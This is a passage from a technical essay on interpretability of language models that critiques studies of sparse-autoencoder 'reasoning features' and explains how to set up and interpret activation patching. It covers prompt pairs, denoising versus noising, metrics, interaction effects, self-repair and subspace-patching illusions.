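A search for counterexamples can reject a good feature if it runs for long enough. Suppose a feature stays active on 90% of genuine paraphrases. Gemini has up to 50 attempts and needs only three failures, so if the attempts were independent, it would find them about 89% of the time. Having to find three false positives as well would make rejection somewhat harder, but the rule still requires a feature to be nearly perfect. Few features would meet that standard, even among those that researchers describe as detecting a language or a topic.

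However, most of the searches were short. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of features met the stopping rule within two rounds, which is at most ten attempts of each kind. (Their table covers 153 features, although the main results cover 248.) A feature that missed 10% of paraphrases would fail three times in ten attempts only about 7% of the time. So the typical rejected feature seems to have failed often, rather than being nearly perfect and rejected only because the search was long. But Gemini chose its wording to defeat the feature, which weakens this argument too, because a feature will fail more often on such texts than on ordinary ones.

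A *positive control*, which runs the same procedure on a feature that should pass, would address this problem directly. Ma and colleagues don't report a positive control, so nobody knows how often their method rejects a feature that does track reasoning. One option would be to train a simple classifier to separate real re-checks, in varied wording, from passages that only contain the usual cue words, and then test the classifier's direction as if it were an SAE feature. If Gemini rejected that direction too, its verdicts on SAE features would be much weaker evidence.

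The procedure also relied too heavily on Gemini, which proposed the hypothesis, wrote the texts meant to confirm it and judged the result. The activations don't depend on Gemini's judgment, so feature 4010 really is active on a sentence about wiping a table. But the procedure doesn't check whether a "non-reasoning" text is free of reasoning, or whether a paraphrase keeps the reasoning of the original. The tyre and ethics examples suggest that Gemini sometimes got this wrong. Human raters who didn't know the feature's activation could label the texts first, and only the texts they agreed on should count.

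The choice of text can also affect which features become candidates. A passage of 64 tokens is about 50 words, which is long enough to plan a subtraction but rarely long enough to notice a conflict with a result from the previous page. Ma and colleagues describe the passages as chunks in one place and as texts truncated to 64 tokens in another. If they kept only the beginning of each chain of thought, their reasoning text would mostly restate the question and announce a plan. That would help explain why so many of the rejected features detect phrases such as "First, I need to" and "Let's break down". Features for reconsidering a step or drawing a conclusion might never have been considered.

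For ordinary text, Ma and colleagues used the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, academic papers and other text that contains plenty of reasoning. They argue that the Pile is a suitable comparison because, although some passages may contain implicit reasoning, none include an explicit chain of thought. This is a fair defence if the goal is to test the features that other researchers find with similar comparisons. But if a feature was active on every sound argument, whether in a journal article or a chain of thought, its activity would differ less between the two collections, and it could easily miss the top 100.

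Both problems limit what can be concluded from the study about features that were never candidates, but they do little to weaken its evidence against the candidates themselves. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion in roughly the same way. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis for further testing, and they don't claim that SAEs can't represent reasoning.

One of their simpler results supports this conclusion and doesn't depend on Gemini. For the Gemma 3 models, they compared the top 100 features from maths problems with the top 100 from general questions at the same layer. The lists shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should be near the top of both. Some features may have just missed the top 100 on one list, but most of these "reasoning features" seem to be tied to one kind of reasoning text.

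### Later tests of the same idea

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that steering such features can change a model's strategy, but also that tests with inserted cues and paraphrases "can challenge an abstract-reasoning label". Two other papers from 2026 provide new data.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the injection test on layer 19 of the distilled R1 model. They again found both token-driven and context-dependent features at that layer, and also at three earlier layers with a different set of SAEs.

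They also improved the paraphrase test by adding two comparisons. One is a shuffled version of the passage, which keeps all the words and destroys the meaning. The other is an unrelated passage, which gives the activation to expect by default. The share of activation that a paraphrase retains is

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{a_{\text{paraphrase}} - a_{\text{unrelated}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

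where each $a$ is the feature's activation on that text. If the activation is 10 on the original, 2 on the unrelated passage and 6 on the paraphrase, the paraphrase retains half. If it is 4 on the shuffled passage, that version retains a quarter. A feature's score is the median for paraphrases minus the median for shuffled text, which in this example would be $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. A negative score means that the feature depends more on the words than on what they say. Scores of this kind are more informative than a verdict of genuine or not genuine, because they show *how much* a feature depends on wording. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven features to the context-dependent ones, so the two tests broadly agree.

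Lin and colleagues then looked for a difference that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. They computed how strongly a small change to each earlier token would affect a feature's activation, and turned these effects into shares $p(t)$ that sum to 1. *Nonlocality* is the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A feature's nonlocality is 0 if a single token has all the influence on it, and 3 if eight tokens have an equal share. When Lin and colleagues picked one context-dependent and one token-driven feature at random, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer. At layer 19, context-dependent features averaged 4.68 and token-driven features 4.38, which correspond to an even spread over about 26 and 21 tokens. The context-dependent features draw on more context, but the difference is modest. It also doesn't show that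 they track reasoning, since a feature for formal prose would draw on more context too.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a positive control in *Beyond Token Scale*. They suspected that SAEs favour individual words because SAEs must reconstruct the activation at every token. One of their alternatives, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and then reconstructs the average. They trained Mean-Chunk and two ordinary token-level SAEs on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same text and dictionary size.

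Wang and colleagues looked in each dictionary for one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, backtracking and conditional assumptions. They fixed the features and the activation cut-offs before testing them on new passages. They also rewrote the passages, either removing the cue words and keeping the reasoning, or the reverse. With the cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

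The low figure supports Ma and colleagues with a different model and a different method of choosing features. The high figure suggests that the problem may lie partly in token-level SAEs, rather than in how the language model represents reasoning. It also shows that the search for counterexamples is strict. A feature that misses a third of its targets would almost certainly produce three failures in 50 attempts, if the misses were deep enough to count. Three false positives would then be enough to reject it, even though it clearly depends much less on cue words than the features it was compared with.

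The Mean-Chunk result also lacks a control that compares the SAE with a simple classifier trained on the averaged activations. The classifier might detect backtracking just as well, which would mean the result came from the averaging rather than the SAE. And because the feature describes a whole passage, it can't show at which token the model switches to backtracking.

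## Setting up and reading an activation patch

To set up an activation patch, a researcher chooses two prompts, a site in the model (which can be limited to a single token position), the run that receives the replacement activation, and a measure of the output. A poor choice of any of these can produce a large, clear effect that has little to do with reasoning.

### The prompt pair

A patch can trace only what differs between the two prompts, because copying an activation that is the same in both runs changes nothing. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find components that respond only to the fact that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions,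 says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The study uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct answer and one that changes its content.

For the Dallas question, the clean prompt could be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table shows three possible corrupted prompts.

| Corrupted prompt | Answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
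| The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | City, state and answer |
| The flower of the state containing Dallas is | Bluebonnet | Requested property and answer |
| Who wrote the novel about Captain Ahab's hunt for a whale? | Herman Melville | Almost everything |

The Oakland prompt changes only the city in the question, so the first step leads to California instead of Texas, while the second step is still to find a capital. Patching between this prompt and the original can trace the city and whatever the model derives from it. The flower prompt keeps the city and state but asks for a different property, so patching with it traces the requested property.

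The Ahab prompt is also a two-step question, but it's a poor choice. It differs in length from the original prompt, so their tokens don't line up by position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length for this reason. The format also changes from an unfinished sentence to a question, and the topic from geography to literature. A patch near the end of the prompt could then favour "Austin" over "Melville" just because it carries the information that the next word is a US city. The resulting map would show strong effects at many sites, none of them specific to Texas.

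Even "Dallas" and "Oakland" are a good match only if the model splits them into the same number of tokens. The model must also answer both prompts correctly, and the two answers must start with different tokens. To keep the answer format fixed, both prompts can list the same options, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does for "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of".

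Changing a single word can still have incidental effects. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while only paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The study changed prompts rather than activations, but patching needs a similar control. For the Dallas question, a researcher could patch in activations from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas. If the answer is no longer "Austin", the site is sensitive to something other than the state.

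*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) includes a control of this kind on a model that answers ten-step questions by applying the same layers repeatedly. The replacement activation came from a question that reached the same intermediate entity by another route. The answer stayed the same in over 98% of cases.

### The site

The residual stream at one layer and position is a good place to start, because it contains everything that earlier components have added there. However, patching it doesn't identify which component added the relevant part.

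If the prompts differ in one token, some results are certain in advance. Patches at positions before the changed word have no effect, because the two runs are identical there. Patching the clean starting vector for "Dallas" into the corrupted run reproduces the clean run, since that vector is the only difference. Patching the last position after the final layer also restores the clean prediction, because the prediction depends only on that vector. These cases are useful for finding bugs, but they aren't evidence about reasoning. The informative results come from the layers and positions in between, where the effect moves from the "Dallas" position to the last one.

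Patching a smaller site supports a more precise claim. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. One attention head had by far the largest effect of any in layer 14, and it copied information about the first number to the position of the second. They then narrowed the site to two directions in a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. Patching the plane containing these directions had about as much effect as patching the whole stream at the next stage.

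Small sites are easy to miss. If ten heads share a task, patching one may barely change the answer. Some researchers therefore patch several adjacent layers together, but Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a peak is evidence about the group of layers, and the layer at its centre may do little alone.

An ordinary patch affects every later component that depends on the patched site. *Path patching* changes only what one chosen later component receives from that site, so it can test whether two components are directly connected.

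### The direction

*Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean one is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Their example is a component C that depends on two others, A and B, in one of two arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions of A and B add up.

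| Arrangement | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | Restores nothing, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| OR: C needs only one of them | Restores the behaviour | Breaks nothing, because B is still clean |
| Adding: C sums A and B | Restores A's share | Removes A's share |

Patching in the wrong direction can make an important component look irrelevant. In their guide for non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues interpret an unchanged output after denoising to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That interpretation would be wrong in an AND arrangement, where the answer needs information from both components A and B, so patching A alone can't restore it.

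Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how noising and denoising can identify different components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If random words replace both words in the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's clean output does not recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

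Choosing a suitable prompt pair can avoid this problem. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", then "Peace" is present in both runs and denoising the head is enough. Similarly, the last step of the Dallas question needs both "Texas" and "capital". The Oakland prompt keeps "capital", so restoring "Texas" can restore the answer. If the corrupted prompt asked for the *flower* of Oakland's state, restoring "Texas" alone would not produce "Austin".

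Both arrangements seem to occur in real models. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each head favours the correct name. For one head that copies this name to the output, the effect was 2.58 logits when denoising but 0.29 when noising, which resembles an OR. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when denoising.

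Chen and colleagues found that OR connections in GPT-2 small came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions. They recommend patching in both directions.

If both prompts are ordinary questions, either can be called the "clean" one. Patching an Oakland activation into the Dallas run is noising if Dallas is the clean prompt and denoising if Oakland is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore runs denoising in both directions on its 160 prompt pairs and treats the results separately.

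### A worked patch

The numbers in this example are invented. The site is the residual stream at the "Dallas" position in a middle layer, and the measure is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean (Dallas) | 3.0 |
| Corrupted (Oakland) | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, with the site clean (denoising) | 2.2 |
| Clean, with the site corrupted (noising) | 1.8 |

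The clean and corrupted runs are 4.0 apart, so

$$\text{restored} = \frac{2.2 - (-1.0)}{4.0} = 80\%, \qquad \text{lost} = \frac{3.0 - 1.8}{4.0} = 30\%$$

A researcher who ran only the denoising patch might say that the site accounts for most of the answer, whereas the noising patch alone would suggest that the site plays a minor role.

Both results can be true because they test the site against different backgrounds. In the noising run, everything except the site starts from the clean prompt, and the logit difference still gets 70% of the way from the corrupted value to the clean one. The site alone gets it 80% of the way. These add up to 150%, so the two contributions overlap. This is close to an OR arrangement, though neither route is quite enough for the full effect. In an AND arrangement, restoring the site would recover little and corrupting it would lose a lot. If the contributions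 simply added, the percentage recovered by restoring the site would equal the percentage lost by corrupting it.

For example, earlier attention heads might have copied "Texas" to the last position, while later heads read it again from the "Dallas" position. Denoising supplies "Texas" to the later heads, but the early copy still carries "California". Noising gives the later heads "California" and leaves "Texas" in the early copy.

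Another possibility is a backup component that becomes active only when the main route fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. These two patches can't distinguish a backup from a second route that is always active, but the gap between 80% and 30% shows an *interaction effect*, the part of a site's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

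The percentages also depend on the size of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If that gap were only 0.1, a negligible change of 0.05 would count as 50% restored.

### Why metrics disagree

The same four runs give different percentages under other metrics. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" are the only answers with appreciable probability, the results are:

| | Logit difference | Probability of "Austin" | Top answer |
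|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 0.95 | Austin |
| Corrupted | −1.0 | 0.27 | Sacramento |
| Denoising | 2.2 | 0.90 | Austin |
| Noising | 1.8 | 0.86 | Austin |
| *Restored by denoising* | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| *Lost by noising* | 30% | 14% | 0% |

The same change in logit difference changes probability more when the two answers are close than when one is far ahead. Raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability of "Austin", while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 4. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does. If many sites each make a modest contribution, accuracy may show no effect for most of them and a large effect for the one that changes the top answer.

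Logit difference can measure partial effects, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can also make a patch look successful when it has only damaged the model. Suppose a patch made "Austin" and "Sacramento" equally unlikely. The logit difference would be 0, which counts as 25% restored in the denoising run even though "Austin" had become less likely. In the noising run, the same damage would count as 75% lost. Such damage can't explain the 80% restored in the worked example, but it could explain the 30% lost. Checking each answer's log-probability separately would help detect this damage, as would the Houston control.

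A metric that compares only two answers can also miss a third. When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. It would have answered 60 if the patched site carried the value of the larger number. The site seems to carry the *position* of the larger number, which came first in the clean prompt. Hindupur and colleagues therefore used a metric that compares the two numbers in the corrupted prompt. For the Dallas question, a researcher should check whether "Austin" is the top answer, not just whether it gained on "Sacramento".

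When a task has many acceptable answers, the metric can average logits over groups of words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the average logits of words for living and non-living things. In that study, probability-based metrics compressed the differences too much. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished explanation than to searching for components.

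### How the advice has changed since 2023

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the key words in prompts to GPT-2 XL, adding random noise or substituting other words. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they found that the peak patching effect in the middle-layer MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution.

They suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. On clean sentences like the one about Mary and John, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, those heads split their attention between the two names, with average weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide this attention recovered the full logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

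The choice of metric also affected how strong a claim the same patches could support about the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, when words in the prompt were replaced, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the name's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Measuring patch effects by probability also failed to detect a head in GPT-2 small that works against the correct name. The name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Measuring by logit difference did detect the head.

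Even the choice of which name to replace changed the results. Replacing the second "John" revealed one of the three main name-copying heads, while replacing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method tested.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words in the prompt where possible, measuring logit difference, and patching single layers before groups. They tested only denoising, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda kept the main recommendations and added the comparison of patching directions and the warning about damage. They also advised using closely matched prompts to explore and more varied ones to confirm the findings.

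Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by denoising and by noising, and their results complicate the advice about exploring. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. However, the name swap hid part of the mechanism, because both prompts contain a repeated name. Noising with that pair would leave four heads that help to process the repetition out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. Agreement between denoising and noising therefore doesn't mean that a search has found everything. It seems best to explore with both kinds of pair.

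*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of multi-step questions, doesn't follow the 2023 advice. It uses random noise and answer probability, so its effect sizes are hard to compare with results from matched prompts and logit differences.

### What one patch shows

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims" and to verify that a component is responsible for a reasoning task. A single patch supports much less than that. As with the feature swap on the same question, the answer alone doesn't settle whether the site carries the city, the state or the capital. The site's effect might also change if another part of the model changed, which patching one site at a time generally can't test, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

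If the Houston control leaves the answer unchanged and denoising makes "Austin" itself more likely, the patch supports only the claim that, on these prompts, the residual stream at "Dallas" in that layer carries something the model's answer depends on.

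## Why a patching result can mislead

Even a patch with good controls can mislead readers about a component's role. The component's effect may depend on the state of the rest of the model, and other components may compensate for its loss. A patch along a single direction may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

In the worked patch on the Dallas question, restoring the site raised the logit difference by 3.2, but corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 1.2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the gap between two such numbers as a quantity worth measuring, the interaction effect. If $Y$ is the logit difference in each of the four runs, then

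$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}} = 3.0 - 2.2 - 1.8 - 1.0 = -2.0$$

They call the denoising effect the *pure effect*. The noising effect is the pure effect plus the interaction. Here the pure effect is $3.2$ and the interaction is $-2.0$, so the noising effect is $1.2$. The interaction is negative because the contributions of the site and the rest of the model overlap.

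The pure effect, despite its name, depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If Oakland is the clean prompt and the measure favours "Sacramento", the same four runs give a pure effect of 1.2, a noising effect of 3.2 and an interaction of *plus* 2.0. The interaction is positive because either copy of "Texas" is nearly enough to produce "Austin", so both must be replaced to get "Sacramento". Neither effect is the component's true contribution, and a researcher should report both.

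Interactions arise because later layers are nonlinear. They receive the component's output together with information that bypassed the component, and they can combine the two in ways that don't simply add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max_z \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert$$

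Here $\delta_M$ is how far switching prompts moves the component's output, and $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. $\Psi$ is the function that the later layers compute from the residual stream, and the last factor is the maximum curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. If $\Psi$ were linear, there would be no interaction.

Suppose the later layers multiplied one number from the component by one number from the rest of the model. If switching prompts changed each number by 1, the interaction would be 1. If it changed each by 0.1, the interaction would shrink a hundredfold, to 0.01, while the pure effect would shrink only tenfold. So when the prompts are similar, the interaction is small even relative to the pure effect.

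Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking every attention head by its average pure effect and again by its average noising effect. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. The correlation was about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts, completing a year and the sentence about Mary and John, which had three unrelated names in its corrupted version. In larger models it fell as low as 0.15 on the names task and 0.10 on the year task.

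These correlations include the many heads that hardly matter, so disagreement about the important heads could be smaller. But even the head with the largest pure effect on the names task ranks only 12th by noising.

A prompt with a chain of thought and the same prompt without one are probably a bad pair. This is an inference from the bound, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test such pairs. Adding a chain of thought can add hundreds of tokens, which changes both the component and nearly everything around it. The upper bound on the interaction is then very large, though the actual interaction could still be small. Two chains of thought that differ in one intermediate number should keep both distances much smaller.

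Groups of components also interact, so whether one group supports the correct answer can depend on the state of another. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and an earlier study assigned 26 of them to the names task. Replacing the outputs of those 26 with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. When the 26 are intact, the other 118 heads help the model, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the 26 are already corrupted, the other 118 push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

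Success on artificial models is weak evidence that a method can handle this interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs, which are commonly used to test methods that search for circuits. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component.

Researchers can check for this interaction by doing all four runs. Every site shares the same clean and corrupted runs, so the check requires only one extra patched run per site. If the interaction is small compared with both effects, either patch gives roughly the same result. If it is large, the researcher should say what state the rest of the model was in when they measured the component's effect.

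### Components that take over

*Self-repair* is when removing a component changes how later components behave, and this change makes up for part of the loss. It can make an important component look unimportant.

The standard example is again the names task in GPT-2 small, where three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the last position. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight *backup name movers* rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

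Self-repair also occurs in factual recall. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer makes another's effect larger. It is therefore unclear whether the layer responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact model or the one that compensates.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. Self-repair occurred in all these families, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting. An average over prompts can therefore hide the fact that removing a head did serious damage on some prompts and none on others.

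Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final residual stream according to the stream's size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Another part of the repair comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is gone.

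Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain the backups in the names task by keeping the scaling factors at their original values. About 80% of the backup heads' growth in importance remained, so most of that growth has another cause.

Even so, a head called a backup may not take over in every experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were corrupted. Other backup heads did become more useful. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another's changed from −0.36, which worked against the correct answer, to 0.24, which supported it. The two studies used different interventions and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

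Backups are also hard to find by testing one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every such test of the intact model. They instead remove each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect of removal grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the main components, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage.

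The method did less well in wider tests. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with the repair it provided in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. These tests used the names task and *induction*, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. None of these studies tests a multi-step reasoning problem. Compensation seems plausible there, since even the Dallas question has two routes to its answer, but this remains untested.

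A researcher who suspects self-repair can test for it by repeating the noising run with the suspected backup components frozen at their outputs from the clean run, so that they can't respond to the patch. In the worked example, noising the site lowered the logit difference by 1.2. If the drop grew to 2.5 with the suspected backups frozen, they had been compensating for 1.3. If it stayed at 1.2, they weren't compensating, and a second route that is always active becomes a better explanation for the overlap. In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight known backups after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by another 0.57.

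It would be a mistake to freeze everything after the site, because the site affects the answer partly *through* later components.

### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

Some patches replace only part of an activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction until patching along it produces the answer the researcher wants. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch changes only how far the activation extends along $v$:

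$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

where $x_A$ comes from the run that supplies the value and $x_B$ from the run that receives it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that patching a subspace of an activation can produce the right answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. This can happen even when the activation has only two coordinates. Suppose the later layers use only the second.

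- The first coordinate is *disconnected*. It differs between the prompts, but the later layers ignore it.
- The second coordinate is *dormant*. It is 0 on both prompts, but it would change the answer if it took another value.

Let $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$, and let $v$ be the diagonal direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$. The components of $x_A$ and $x_B$ along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, so the patch adds $1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)$.

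| What the patch replaces | Activation afterwards | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. It copies part of the difference between the prompts from the coordinate that the later layers ignore into the coordinate that they use, something the model never does on its own.

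MLPs are especially prone to the problem. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Activity along those dimensions can still differ between prompts, because the neurons receive the residual stream as input. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the problem wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

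"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes a DAS direction trained in the layer 8 MLP on the names task to carry which of the two names comes first. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% once the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output was removed. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the logit difference by 8%. The paper also reports finding an effective direction after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that training had put the information there for the model to use.

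Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It cut the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model usually switched to the other name. The cut was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers ignore, and patching the whole residual stream at that position produced a cut of 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where nothing from earlier layers can bypass the patch at that position.

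### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry is common, but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information, one that interpretability methods should be able to discover. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper.

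Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. Their counterexample is a tiny network from an earlier, longer version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third unit clearly carries the signal. Wu and colleagues split that unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction gives 5, but patching along the remaining part gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction that everyone considers faithful.

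However, the remaining part has a length of only 0.45, and the patch formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the same patch gives exactly 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the drop larger, but it makes the drop smaller. The misleading direction also passes in this network, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the remaining part always points along it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

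Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The MLP patch made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They warn that a percentage reduction in logit difference can look large when the original difference is tiny.

That warning is fair, but it doesn't apply here. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% cut is roughly 1.5 logits, which changes the odds more than fourfold. Several components usually share such a task, so a single component that had this effect in normal runs would matter.

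Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could just mean "give the other prompt's answer", and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. Makelov and colleagues themselves say in the 2024 version that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

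Researchers still dispute whether the MLP direction counts as something the model represents. It could be one of two representations whose effects normally cancel, or an accident of geometry. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLPs contain such pairs. Either way, the whole-MLP patch is strong evidence against the claim that people would usually make after a successful DAS patch, that this MLP supplies the name-position signal in normal runs.

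### Using the whole activation as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with a whole-activation patch into a general check. They split an activation into perpendicular parts and prove that, if the later layers are approximately linear, the output changes from patching each part separately add up to the change from patching the whole activation. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, patching the other diagonal, $(0.71, -0.71)$, changes the output by −1, which exactly cancels the first diagonal's +1.

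Training can favour such directions because the usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, even beyond what the network itself produces. On one sentence task, DAS found a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept DAS but trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

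When patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the larger number overstates how much the network itself does at that site. The model may still use the direction in normal runs. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, for example, has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. The problem is more serious if the whole-activation patch has no effect, as in the MLP, and a researcher then needs independent evidence that the model uses the direction at all.

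### Activations that no prompt produces

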